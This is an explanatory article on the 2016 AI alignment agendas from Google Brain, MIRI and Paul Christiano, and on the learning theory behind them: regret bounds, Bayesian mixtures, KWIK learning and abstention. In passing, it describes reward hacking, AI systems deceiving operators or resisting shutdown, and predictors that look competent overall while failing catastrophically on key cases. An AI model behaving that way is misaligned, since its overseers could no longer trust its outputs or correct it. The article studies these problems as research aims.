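# How the machine-learning alignment agendas of 2016 stated safety problems: provable learning bounds and empirical challenges

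## The three agendas and the learning theory they used

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Research on AI safety, or AI alignment, tries to make such programs do what their designers and users want, including in situations nobody foresaw during training. In 2015 and 2016, three bodies of work turned this aim into lists of technical problems about learning systems. They were a paper led by researchers at Google Brain, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and a series of essays by Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley. MIRI is a nonprofit that had until then worked mostly on the mathematics of idealised reasoners.

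Christiano also co-wrote the Google Brain paper and supplied many of the first ideas for MIRI's agenda. Some problems appear in more than one of the three agendas under different names, but the agendas differ on what would count as a solution. For some problems the researchers wanted a theorem that bounds how often a learner fails, and for others an experiment in which a system measurably outperforms an existing method.

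### Authors, dates and debts

Christiano's essays came first, and the ones MIRI later cited date from September 2015 to April 2016. On *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he described them as speculations on the design of safe and efficient AI systems. A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported the work. Filan (2021), interviewing Christiano for the podcast AXRP, said that he finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went on to alignment research at OpenAI. His training shows in the essays, which keep returning to what a learner can guarantee.

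He called the subject "AI control" and later switched to "alignment". The website Arbital keeps copies of his essays. One of them, *Scalable AI control* (December 2015), defines the problem as getting AI systems to do what we want "to the best of their abilities". He wanted techniques that scale, meaning that they keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. He guessed that the path AI actually took would turn out fine without any work on control, but he studied worse paths because early work might make them harmless.

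The Google Brain paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), appeared on 21 June 2016, the same day as OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), a short notice by Christiano and Greg Brockman. The paper's six authors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, John Schulman of OpenAI, and Christiano, whom the paper lists under Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They wanted problems "ready for experimentation today" and illustrated all five with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

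- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, even if nobody listed vases among the things to spare.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess should not earn it by shutting its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should learn to bin sweet wrappers and put stray phones aside, although it can only rarely check with the people who might own them.
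- Safe exploration: the robot should try out ways of mopping without ever trying a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift, which is a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use: a robot that learned its methods in an office should notice that a factory floor is another kind of place.

Olah (2016) explained this choice of problems in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He wrote that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative, and that he wanted to ground the discussion in real machine learning research.

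MIRI had started on its own list before that paper came out. On 4 May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that three of its researchers, half the team, would spend most of their time for at least a year on a new question: what if techniques similar to present-day machine learning succeed in producing general AI? The full agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, followed on 27 July and listed eight topics.

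1. Inductive ambiguity identification: get a system to notice when its training data leave the right classification of a new case undetermined, and to ask a person.
2. Robust human imitation: train a system to do what a human would do on complex and difficult tasks, such as answering questions in ordinary language.
3. Informed oversight: train a system to act in ways that help its overseer judge the action, for instance by disclosing that a story it wrote borrows from another.
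4. Generalizable environmental goals: give a system a goal about the world, such as a sandwich in the room, that it cannot meet by fooling its own sensors.
5. Conservative concepts: get a system that has seen many ordinary screwdrivers to make another ordinary one, and not a minute one that just about qualifies.
6. Impact measures: find a penalty that deters a house-building system from stripping the neighbours' houses for materials but does not deter it from housing anyone.
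7. Mild optimization: build systems that stop once they have achieved the goal pretty well.
8. Averting instrumental incentives: build systems that have no default reason to deceive their operators, resist being switched off or compete for resources.

Christiano influenced the first topics on that list. MIRI's July announcement, *New paper*, ties the first three to act-based agents, his term for systems that follow their user's short-term preferences about each action and have no long-term goal of their own. Taylor and colleagues thank him for "seeding many of the initial ideas" and say that he strongly influenced the topics of imitation and informed oversight. They also adopted his requirement that techniques scale. They thank Amodei and Olah to a lesser degree. The May notice credits both of them, along with Steinhardt, for discussion, so the two groups were talking weeks before either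 paper was public.

Ideas went the other way too, though fewer of them. Amodei and colleagues thank Taylor, among others, for helpful discussions. Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, influenced it more. Informal writings by two of the six, including his blog, inspired parts of the paper, and its treatment of scarce feedback under scalable oversight "draws heavily" on one of his essays. Christiano, a learning theorist, contributed to all three agendas, so the work was not split between theorists at MIRI and experimenters at Google.

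### Hypotheses, examples and guarantees

In learning theory, a learner chooses from a fixed set of candidate rules or models, called the hypothesis class. A crude spam filter's class might contain every rule of the form "call the message spam if it has more than *k* exclamation marks", with one hypothesis for each value of *k*. Realizability is the assumption that one hypothesis in the class is correct. This is a strong assumption for the spam filter and for most other problems. Amodei and colleagues call the same assumption a well-specified model and warn that nature is often more complicated than the model family can capture.

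Another assumption is that the examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each one is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. The spam filter breaks this assumption too. As Taylor and colleagues point out, spammers change their messages in response to filters, so the mail a filter receives in use depends on how the filter behaves.

These assumptions determine what anyone can guarantee about the learner. Christiano described two kinds of guarantee in Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*. Under a batch guarantee, a learner trains on many examples and then faces a new one from the same distribution. On average, it will do almost as well as the best predictor in some comparison class, such as all linear classifiers or every strategy that a living human could carry out. Christiano thought batch guarantees were nearly useless for rigorous work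 on real systems, because data collected after training usually follow a different distribution.

An online guarantee requires no assumption about the source of the data. In online learning, the learner answers each example before it sees the next. On any sequence of examples, its total performance is guaranteed to be close to that of the best fixed member of the comparison class, and the gap between the two totals is called the regret. The best member need not be correct. If every rule about exclamation marks is bad, the learner is guaranteed only to do almost as well as the best of those rules.

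Mathematicians call this setting prediction with expert advice. *Freezing and Sleeping* (2010) describes it as a game in which, each round, every expert recommends an action, the learner picks its own, the outcome appears, and the learner and experts all suffer a loss. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) restates the standard result that, with *N* experts, *T* rounds and losses between 0 and 1, a randomised algorithm exists whose expected regret is at most of the order of √(*T* log *N*), even if an adversary picks the outcomes. For 1,024 experts and a million rounds, the square root is about 2,600, so up to a constant factor the expected regret is at most about 0.3 per cent of the number of rounds.

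The regret bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of experts, because the learner finds out after each round how all of them did, including those it ignored. A learner that acts in the world may not get this feedback. If one button in a thousand gives a reward, and pressing a button reveals only what that button does, the learner may have to press nearly all of them. Christiano's rule of thumb is that regret is logarithmic in the size of the class of strategies when a learner can evaluate strategies without using them, as in prediction, and typically linear when it cannot.

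In the expert game, the learner sees the outcome every round. Human judgment is scarcer, so in active learning the learner chooses which examples a human should label. If the spam filter's *k* can be any whole number from 0 to 1,023 and one value is right, asking about a message with 512 exclamation marks eliminates half the hypotheses whichever way the human answers. Ten well-chosen questions are enough to find the right cut-off, whereas a learner that takes messages as they arrive must wait until some happen to fall on either side of it.

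The trick depends heavily on realizability and on a simple hypothesis class. Taylor and colleagues noted that work on active learning usually assumed either a very simple hypothesis class or i.i.d. test data from a distribution the learner could already sample in training. They considered both assumptions "far too strong" for the systems they had in mind.

### The mixture bound

Christiano's essays and several later results rely heavily on one inequality. It concerns predictors that state probabilities and are scored by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The loss is zero if the predictor gave that outcome probability 1, one bit if it gave 1/2, ten bits if it gave 1/1024, and infinite if it gave 0.

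The sum of the logarithms of several probabilities is the logarithm of their product. If we multiply the probabilities a predictor gave to each outcome, given the outcomes before it, we get the probability it gave to the whole sequence. So its total log loss on a sequence *x* is −log₂ *P*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is the probability it gave to *x*.

A Bayesian mixture is a predictor that averages many hypotheses. Each hypothesis *h* starts with a prior weight *w*(*h*), and the weights sum to 1. In every round the mixture averages the hypotheses' predictions, and it counts each hypothesis in proportion to its prior weight times the probability that it gave to the outcomes so far. For the whole sequence this comes to

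*M*(*x*) = Σ *w*(*h*) · *P*ₕ(*x*), with the sum running over all hypotheses *h*.

No term of the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Pick any hypothesis *g*, with weight *w*:

*M*(*x*) ≥ *w* · *P*ᵍ(*x*).

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns the inequality round:

−log₂ *M*(*x*) ≤ −log₂ *P*ᵍ(*x*) + log₂(1/*w*).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, and the right side is the total log loss of *g* plus a constant. The mixture therefore loses at most log₂(1/*w*) bits more than *g*, on any sequence of any length. If a thousand hypotheses share the prior equally, *w* is 1/1000 and the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them. For a million hypotheses, the bound is 20 bits. Unlike the regret in the expert game above, this bound does not grow with the number of rounds.

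The derivation assumes nothing about where *x* comes from, and *g* need not be true. If the true distribution is among the hypotheses and has at least some fixed share of the prior, the prior contains a "grain of truth". The mixture's total loss then stays within a constant of that of a predictor that uses the true distribution from the start. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that, in this setting, the mixture's expected total loss also stays close to that predictor's for other loss functions.

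Nobody has the computing power to run a mixture over all the models one might care about, so for a real system the 10 bits are an assumption about how good the predictor is.

### When the errors fall

Whether losing ten bits over a million rounds matters depends on when the learner loses them, which the bound does not determine.

Suppose that hypothesis *g*, with weight 1/1024, predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty, and that the remaining weight is on a hypothesis that treats each outcome as a coin flip. The mixture's predictions are mostly guesses at first, and its loss over the first ten rounds is about 9 bits. By then the coin-flip hypothesis has lost so much weight that the loss over all later rounds totals only 1 bit, which fits the reassuring picture of a learner that makes its mistakes early and then becomes competent.

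The total loss is the same if the coin-flipper is replaced by a rival that makes the same predictions as *g* for 999,999 rounds, then gives the wrong answer probability 1 on the millionth. The rival keeps its full weight until then, so the mixture predicts perfectly. On the millionth round, the mixture gives the truth a probability of 1/1024 and loses all 10 bits at once.

Hutter proved in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that when the true distribution is in the class, the mixture's loss on individual rounds also converges to the informed predictor's. This rules out mistakes continuing at a steady rate forever, but the mixture could still make a mistake on the millionth round.

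This hardly matters for a weather forecaster, but it matters a great deal if the millionth prediction can cause a catastrophe, which in these models means a mistake so bad that later good performance cannot make up for it. An adversarial hypothesis can do damage without having much more weight than the intended model. *Active learning for opaque predictors* considers a predictor that splits its belief evenly between the two, where the adversarial hypothesis disagrees with the intended model only in a few "strategically chosen situations". By the mixture bound, the even split adds at most one bit to the predictor's total loss. The first piece of feedback on one of those situations eliminates the adversarial hypothesis, but the predictor may have made many decisions by then.

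Christiano described a case in which even the small total gives no protection. A predictor matches human forecasters overall and can also predict trivial details that look random to a human. By outperforming the forecasters on these details, it can offset completely wrong answers to important questions, and its total will still look human-level. If there are more trivial details than important questions, it can get every important question wrong. He called such behaviour very unnatural and did not expect it of a real system, but an online guarantee alone does not rule it out.

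### Problems stated as bounds and problems stated as experiments

A problem stated as a bound specifies a setting, the assumptions a solver may use, and the number of failures allowed. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees of this form, under which a system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. They saw a precedent in KWIK learning, where the learner must answer accurately or say that it does not know. In its May notice, MIRI had also asked for statistical bounds on how often a system errs and how often it asks for help, to be established before anyone deployed the system.

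In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, published on Arbital in January 2016, Christiano described a system that answers 100,000 questions a day, while a human has time to answer only one of them for use as training data. A day is bad if any of the system's answers is unacceptable. Christiano asked how low a limit on the number of bad days could be guaranteed, assuming that the questions are i.i.d. from day to day and that the predictor's total log loss is at most 10 bits above that of a predictor known to be good enough. Picking the training question at random gives a limit of a million bad days, and Christiano wanted one that does not depend on the number of questions per day.

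An empirical challenge specifies a task, a baseline and a measurable improvement. Amodei and colleagues proposed one for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. The task is a simple control problem, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible in a random 10 per cent of episodes. The baseline is an ordinary algorithm that discards the other 90 per cent. Success means learning nearly as fast as if the reward had been visible in every episode.

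Both problems concern learning from very little human feedback, and both draw on Christiano's writing. A proof of his bound would hold in every case that meets its assumptions, including cases where the predictor's errors are adversarial, but it would guarantee nothing where the assumptions fail. The pole-balancing result would need no assumptions about hypothesis classes or priors, but it would be evidence about other tasks only to the extent that they resemble pole-balancing.

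## Inductive ambiguity identification and learners that know what they know

The first problem on MIRI's list is getting a system to ask a person about cases that its training data leave undetermined. A system that asked about everything would make no mistakes but would be useless, so a solution has to bound both the number of mistakes and the number of questions.

Taylor and colleagues wanted a system to make no significant mistakes after some initial period, and conceded that this may look extreme compared with ordinary uses of machine learning. They wanted this limit because human values are too complex to write down and have to be learned from examples, and even a small mistake can be catastrophic in a safety-critical system. They thought distributional shift, a problem from the Google Brain paper, posed the same technical challenge.

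### The tank story

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told in 1992. The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They find that all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network has learned to measure brightness.

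The tank story is almost certainly untrue. The Dreyfuses called it a "legend". In their version, which *Detecting Tanks* (2015) quotes, there are no Soviet tanks, and the network had to tell woods with half-hidden tanks from the same woods without any. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory retellings and concludes that the story is "definitely not real as usually told". It probably began at a meeting in Los Angeles in the 1960s, where somebody presented a network that could detect tanks and the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The researchers had put their training set together in a way that ruled this out.

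This kind of failure has happened in practice, though. Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his laboratory that identified bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. Slides of different bugs were made on different days, and the size of the air bubbles in the slides also varied from day to day, so the classifier was identifying the bugs by the bubbles.

A good tank classifier would detect that its training pictures included no Soviet tanks under cloud, and would request guidance. An ordinary neural network instead finds a simple boundary that separates the training pictures, and is then overconfident about new ones. A Bayesian classifier might detect the ambiguity if one of its variables represented whether brightness matters to the label. It would then be uncertain about exactly those pictures in which brightness and tank type suggest different labels.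 Taylor and colleagues remark that this depends on having the right variables, which is hard in practice.

### Why active learning and conformal prediction were not enough

An active learner keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far and looks for an example on which they disagree. In the tank case, it might select or even synthesise a picture of an American tank in sunshine, and a single label for that picture would eliminate the brightness rule. This is close to what MIRI wanted, but the guarantees for rich hypothesis classes needed i.i.d. data. That assumption could fail for the tank classifier, as it does for the spam filter, because the Soviets might learn of the classifier and disguise their tanks as American ones. Taylor and colleagues expected that, even without an enemy, the world would contain regularities that the training data lacked.

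They also considered conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. For an ambiguous tank, it would usually output both labels, which flags the ambiguity. It guarantees that the set contains the right label some chosen share of the time, say 95 per cent, provided the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. That assumption is only slightly weaker than i.i.d., and disguised tanks that turn up only after deployment violate it. Even when the assumption holds, a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day at 95 per cent could leave out the right answer 5,000 times a day, when even one error may be too many.

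### The KWIK protocol

KWIK stands for "knows what it knows". Li, Littman and Walsh devised the framework in *Knows What It Knows* (2008) for reinforcement learning, where a program's own choices determine which data it sees.

Their opening example is a program that repeatedly crosses a network of paths, looking for the lowest-cost route. Three numbers describe each stretch of path, and its cost is a weighted sum of the three, using weights the program isn't given. On its first trip, the program learns that a stretch described by (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one described by (1, 0, 0) costs 1. If it makes the natural guess that all three weights are 1, it will calculate that the route it has just taken costs 13 and the two alternatives cost 14 each, so it will repeat the same route forever, even though one of the alternatives actually costs 12.

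A program that keeps track of what it knows does better. A stretch described by (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, because (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0). The cost of (0, 0, 1) could still be anything, so the program checks it. The cost turns out to be 0, and the program can now work out every cost in the network. Each time it meets a cost it cannot work out, it gains a description that is linearly independent of the earlier ones. With *d* numbers per description, that can happen at most *d* times.

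The general protocol is a game between a learner and an environment.

1. Both know the hypothesis class *H*, a tolerance ε and an allowed failure probability δ. The environment secretly picks a target *h*\* from *H*.
2. In each round the environment chooses any input *x* it likes and shows it to the learner.
3. The learner either gives an answer or says "don't know".
4. An answer must lie within ε of *h*\*(*x*). A single answer outside that range makes the whole run a failure.
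5. After "don't know", and only then, the learner sees a label for *x*. The label may be exact or noisy.

A KWIK algorithm fails on a run with probability at most δ. It can output "don't know" only a limited number of times, however long the run lasts. Ideally this limit is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

The environment chooses the inputs adversarially, so they can include disguised tanks. The learner receives a label only when it says "don't know", so nobody corrects its confident errors. This fits a system whose overseers review only the cases it refers to them, and it is why the learner has to be right every time it answers.

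### The elimination algorithm

If the class is finite and the labels are exact, a short algorithm wins the game. The learner keeps a set *V* of the hypotheses that agree with every label so far, starting with all of *H*. When an input *x* arrives, the learner computes the prediction of each hypothesis in *V*.

- If they all predict the same thing, the learner gives that answer.
- If they differ, it says "don't know", sees the label, and removes from *V* every hypothesis that predicted something else.

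This learner never gives a wrong answer, and it outputs "don't know" at most |*H*| − 1 times, where |*H*| is the number of hypotheses. The first claim holds because *h*\* is in *H* by realizability and each label is what *h*\* predicts, so the learner never removes *h*\*. Whenever the members of *V* agree, they therefore agree with *h*\*, and the answer is correct.

For the second part, suppose the hypotheses in *V* disagree. The label can match only one of the predictions, so at least one hypothesis leaves *V*. Since *V* starts with |*H*| members and never loses *h*\*, such disagreements can happen at most |*H*| − 1 times.

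The proof places no limit on when the learner asks its questions. The last one may come on the millionth round, as may the Bayesian mixture's one large error, but the KWIK learner asks for help instead of giving a wrong answer as the mixture does. Asking is safe if a person is available and the decision can wait.

The drawback is that with a million hypotheses, the KWIK learner might need to ask 999,999 questions, because each may remove only one hypothesis. A learner that always answers with the majority of *V* would make fewer than 20 mistakes if it sees the labels, because each mistake removes at least half of *V*.

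The algorithm still needs far fewer questions than memorising answers does. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one of the regulars starts a fight whenever he is there, unless one particular peacemaker is there too. With 20 regulars, there are 20 × 19 = 380 hypotheses about who the two are, so the owner needs at most 379 questions to predict fights. Memorising the outcome for each possible group could take about a million.

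### The tank example worked through

Suppose the tank classifier has four hypotheses about which pictures should be labeled "US tank": those where the tank is American, those where the sky is cloudy, those where both are true, and those where at least one is true.

| Picture | US type | Cloudy | US and cloudy | US or cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tank under cloud (training) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
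| Soviet tank in sun (training) | no | no | no | no |
| US tank in sun | yes | no | no | yes |
| Soviet tank under cloud | no | yes | no | yes |

The training pictures are all of the first two sorts, and all four hypotheses label them correctly, so all four stay in *V* no matter how many such pictures the army supplies.

Then a picture of an American tank in sunshine arrives. Two hypotheses predict yes and two predict no, so the learner asks the human, who answers yes. This leaves "US type" and "US or cloudy". The next picture shows a Soviet tank under cloud, and the two remaining hypotheses predict different answers. The learner asks again, the human answers no, and only "US type" remains. The learner has asked two questions, within the bound of 4 − 1 = 3, and it labels every later picture correctly.

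Removing "US type" and "US or cloudy" leaves no correct hypothesis in the class. When the American tank in sunshine arrives, both remaining hypotheses predict no, so the learner answers "not a US tank" with full confidence. Because it does not ask for the correct label, it never discovers the error and will go on misclassifying every American tank it sees in sunshine.

The example is also easy because somebody has already reduced each picture to type and weather. A real classifier starts from pixels, and its hypotheses are rules about pixels.

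### Bounds for noisy labels and linear classes

People do not always label pictures consistently. In a 2016 EA Global talk, written up as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor treated the right answer for an image as the probability that a human would call it a cat. The learner has to state that probability to within ε, but when it queries a human, it receives only that person's yes or no.

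In the simplest case, the learner has a single input and must learn the bias of a coin. By a standard concentration inequality, (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) flips are enough to estimate the bias to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. To get within 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence, the learner outputs "don't know" about 1,060 times, whereas with exact labels it would output it only once.

Li and colleagues give bounds for several classes, among them these.

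| Hypothesis class | Labels | Limit on "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| *N* hypotheses | exact | *N* − 1 |
| Linear functions of *d* variables | exact | *d* |
| One coin of unknown bias | noisy | (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) |
| *N* hypotheses that give probabilities | noisy | of order (*N*/ε²) ln(*N*/δ) |
| Linear functions of *d* variables | noisy | of order *d*³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors |

The fourth bound follows from their method for combining learners. Suppose there are two hypotheses, one of which is right. If their predictions are within ε of each other, the learner can safely answer with the average. Otherwise it asks for the label, but one noisy label is not enough to rule out either hypothesis. The learner therefore adds up each hypothesis's squared errors over the rounds where the two disagreed. After on the order of (1/ε²) ln(1/δ) such rounds, the right hypothesis almost certainly has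 the smaller total, and the learner drops the other. With *N* hypotheses, it compares them in pairs.

The bound for learning linear functions is much larger when the labels are noisy than when they are exact. With ten variables and a tolerance of 0.1, *d*³/ε⁴ is ten million, while the bound for exact labels is ten questions. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) presents an algorithm that needs fewer samples and less computation than the one with this noisy-label bound.

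A Bayesian mixture can also serve as a KWIK learner. In *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013), the learner gives each of *K* hypotheses a weight of 1/*K* and estimates how far the mixture's prediction could be from the truth. It outputs the prediction if this estimate is at most ε and "don't know" otherwise. With probability 1 − δ, it therefore outputs "don't know" on a late round where the mixture alone would make a large error.

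### Where KWIK learning breaks down

Some very simple classes require too many examples for a KWIK learner. Suppose exactly one of the 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits is labeled yes. A learner that is allowed mistakes can answer no every time until it is wrong, and it will be wrong only once. A KWIK learner cannot answer no to a new string while that string might be the yes. As *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) points out, in the worst case it needs 2ⁿ − 1 examples before it is certain, which is about a billion for 30 bits.

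Li and colleagues give a similar example with rules of the form "features 2, 5 and 9 are all present". With *n* features, a learner that predicts "no" when unsure makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need to ask on the order of 2 to the power *n*/2 questions. With 100 features, that is at most 101 mistakes against about a quadrillion questions. In both examples, the learner that makes few mistakes assumes that an unfamiliar case is a "no", which is unsafe if the exception is a catastrophe. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for classes such as small finite sets and low-dimensional linear functions, and they named neural networks as a class to aim for.

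Realizability is the deeper difficulty. Taylor said in her talk that the universe will not be in a learner's hypothesis class, because the hypotheses have to fit inside the learner. Li and colleagues' definition still limits the number of questions when the target lies outside *H*, but it no longer requires accuracy. A learner with no correct hypothesis can stop asking and be wrong indefinitely, as in the second tank example. The elimination algorithm detects this problem only if *V* becomes empty. Taylor and colleagues wanted a learner that would detect patterns none of its hypotheses could model and flag the predictions those patterns put in doubt.

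Li and colleagues had left the unrealizable case as an open problem. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) addressed it with "agnostic" learning, which does not assume that the class contains a correct hypothesis and allows even the best one to be somewhat wrong. The paper showed that an efficient agnostic learner still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, even linear functions may require a number of labels exponential in the number of dimensions, *d*, in this setting. When the labels are exact and the rule is exactly linear, *d* labels are enough.

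### Taylor's Bayesian version

KWIK learning represents ambiguity as disagreement between specific hypotheses. Taylor proposed starting instead from a single probability distribution over all the answers at once.

Let *f* stand for a complete assignment of labels, yes or no, to every possible input. The system has a prior *Q* over such assignments. There is also an unknown "true" prior *P*, which is the one the system ought to have had. The system should do almost as well, on average over *P*, as if it had known *P* from the start. This is hopeless if *P* and *Q* can differ in any way whatever, so Taylor added a grain-of-truth assumption:

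*Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k* for every *f*.

*Q* must assign each *f* at least 1/*k* of the probability that *P* assigns it. Equivalently, *Q* is a mixture that gives weight 1/*k* to *P* and the remaining weight to some other distribution. Subtracting *P*(*f*)/*k* from *Q*(*f*) for every *f* leaves values that are nonnegative by assumption and sum to 1 − 1/*k*, so rescaling them gives the other distribution.

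By the mixture bound, a system that predicts with *Q* then loses at most log₂ *k* bits more than one that predicts with *P*.

The assumption also limits how far *Q* can underestimate the probability of rare disasters. Summing the inequality over all the assignments in which an event *E* occurs gives *P*(*E*) ≤ *k* · *Q*(*E*). If *k* is 1,000 and *Q* assigns a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion, its true probability is at most one in a million. A system can therefore treat an action as ambiguous whenever *Q* assigns disaster more than some tiny probability, and ask before taking it. KWIK learning has no comparable guarantee when its hypothesis class doesn't contain the right hypothesis.

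Once the system has seen labels *D*, the factor *k* in this inequality becomes *k* · *Q*(*D*)/*P*(*D*). It shrinks if *P* predicted the labels better than *Q*, and grows if *Q* did better. Under *P*, the average of *Q*(*D*)/*P*(*D*) is at most 1, so the chance that the factor has grown a hundredfold at any given time is at most 1 in 100.

Taylor's assumption is weaker than realizability in that it does not require any individual rule to be right. *P* may also be unsure about a great deal. *Q* must contain a good set of beliefs, such as those of a sensible person who has not seen the data either, but the learner does not need to know which part of *Q* is the good one.

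The assumption still requires a good distribution to be included with non-negligible weight, and nobody can check this for a trained network. Taylor and colleagues added that reasoning with a full joint distribution over all answers would be intractable, so a real system would need good approximations.

In her talk, Taylor described the work as unfinished. Initial results suggested that a system could do fairly well under this assumption while avoiding catastrophic behaviour in at least some cases, such as online supervised learning. Her later scheme for mixtures of good and bad predictors is related to Christiano's question about imitating a human with few failures.

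### Hypotheses that leave some things open

Realizability is implausible mainly because an ordinary hypothesis has to describe the whole environment. A model of a kitchen that gets the crockery right but the people wrong is false. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025), whose funders included MIRI, developed a theory in which a hypothesis can leave parts of the environment unspecified.

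Their learner picks an action in each round, sees an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. An ordinary hypothesis assigns one probability distribution over outcomes to each action, but theirs assigns a convex set of distributions, meaning a set that also contains every mixture of its members. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution lies in the set on every round. The distribution can vary within the set in any way, even adversarially and in response to what the learner did earlier.

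In one example, a household robot can describe its own movements and the behaviour of objects with fixed probabilities. It cannot do this for people, who may also change their behaviour in response to it. A hypothesis can be exact about the objects while allowing a wide range of behaviour for the people. Several hypotheses can be true at once, some more informative than others, and the hypothesis that anything may happen is always true.

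The guarantee depends on how informative the true hypothesis is. For each action, Appel and Kosoy take the worst expected reward that the hypothesis allows. The highest of these is the hypothesis's maximin value, and they measure regret against it. Suppose a true hypothesis is that one lever on a machine always has an expected reward of at least 0.7. A learner with low regret will then average nearly 0.7 or more, but the guarantee doesn't cover the extra 0.1 if the lever's actual average is 0.8. If the hypothesis is that anything may happen, the learner is guaranteed nothing beyond the minimum possible reward.

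To predict outcomes, the learner runs a simulated betting market with one bettor for each hypothesis. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The bettor for a true hypothesis makes a reliable profit whenever the odds are far from what its hypothesis allows. Its wealth cannot exceed the fixed total, so the odds cannot stay far off for long. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error over all rounds is at most ln(2|*H*|/δ), where each round's error is a squared distance between the market's prediction and the set of predictions the true hypothesis allows. For a thousand hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 12, however many rounds there are. Like the mixture bound, it grows logarithmically with the number of hypotheses.

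One more bettor, a pessimist, profits whenever the market's prediction of reward is higher than what the learner gets. This bettor is needed because a prediction can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, predicting a reward of 0.9 from the lever is consistent with the hypothesis that the lever gives at least 0.7. The learner then looks for actions that either earn a high reward or help to tell the remaining hypotheses apart.

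For problems with a finite number of states and actions, the regret over *T* episodes grows as √*T*, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as *T* to the power 2/3. At a million episodes the two terms are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring factors for the size of the problem. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the same rate.

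This relaxes realizability much further than agnostic KWIK did, and the extra data it requires is manageable. But the learner cannot output "don't know", and regret is summed over all rounds. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a disaster in one round adds at most 1 to the regret, so a bound of order 1,000 allows many disasters.

### Abstention for richer classes

Other theorists kept the option to answer "don't know" and looked for ways to learn richer classes than Li and colleagues could handle. The full KWIK requirements cannot be met for these classes. Montasser (2026) notes in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* that a learner that abstains cannot learn even intervals on a line if an adversary picks every input. Suppose the learner knows that 3 is inside the interval and 4 is outside. The adversary asks about 3.5, then about the middle of whichever half is still uncertain,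 and so on without end. Each time, the learner must either abstain or risk an error.

A learner can abstain less if it is allowed a fixed number of mistakes. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes this model as lying between ordinary online learning, which has no abstentions, and KWIK, which has no errors. For some infinite classes, allowing mistakes gives much better bounds on the number of abstentions. In the example of the single 30-bit string, a learner allowed one mistake needs no questions, while a KWIK learner may need a billion.

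Abstention can also reduce the number of labels needed to train a neural network. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives an active learning algorithm for neural networks that can abstain. The number of labels it needs grows only as a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the error the user will accept. The bound holds for very small ε, but not for ε = 0.

The work closest to MIRI's concerns restricts the adversary. Some inputs come i.i.d. from a fixed distribution, an adversary inserts the rest, and the learner never knows which are which. The learner is penalized for abstaining on an ordinary input but not on an inserted one. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) assumes realizability and an adversary that fixes its insertions in advance. It shows that, for every class of finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexible a class is), a learner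 that does not know the distribution can keep both mistakes and penalized abstentions to a vanishing share of the rounds. Whether this also holds against an adversary that reacts to the learner remains open for such classes in general.

In several of the algorithms, the learner answers only if a wrong answer would rule out a substantial part of the remaining hypotheses, a principle that *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) states explicitly. This limits how many mistakes the learner can make.

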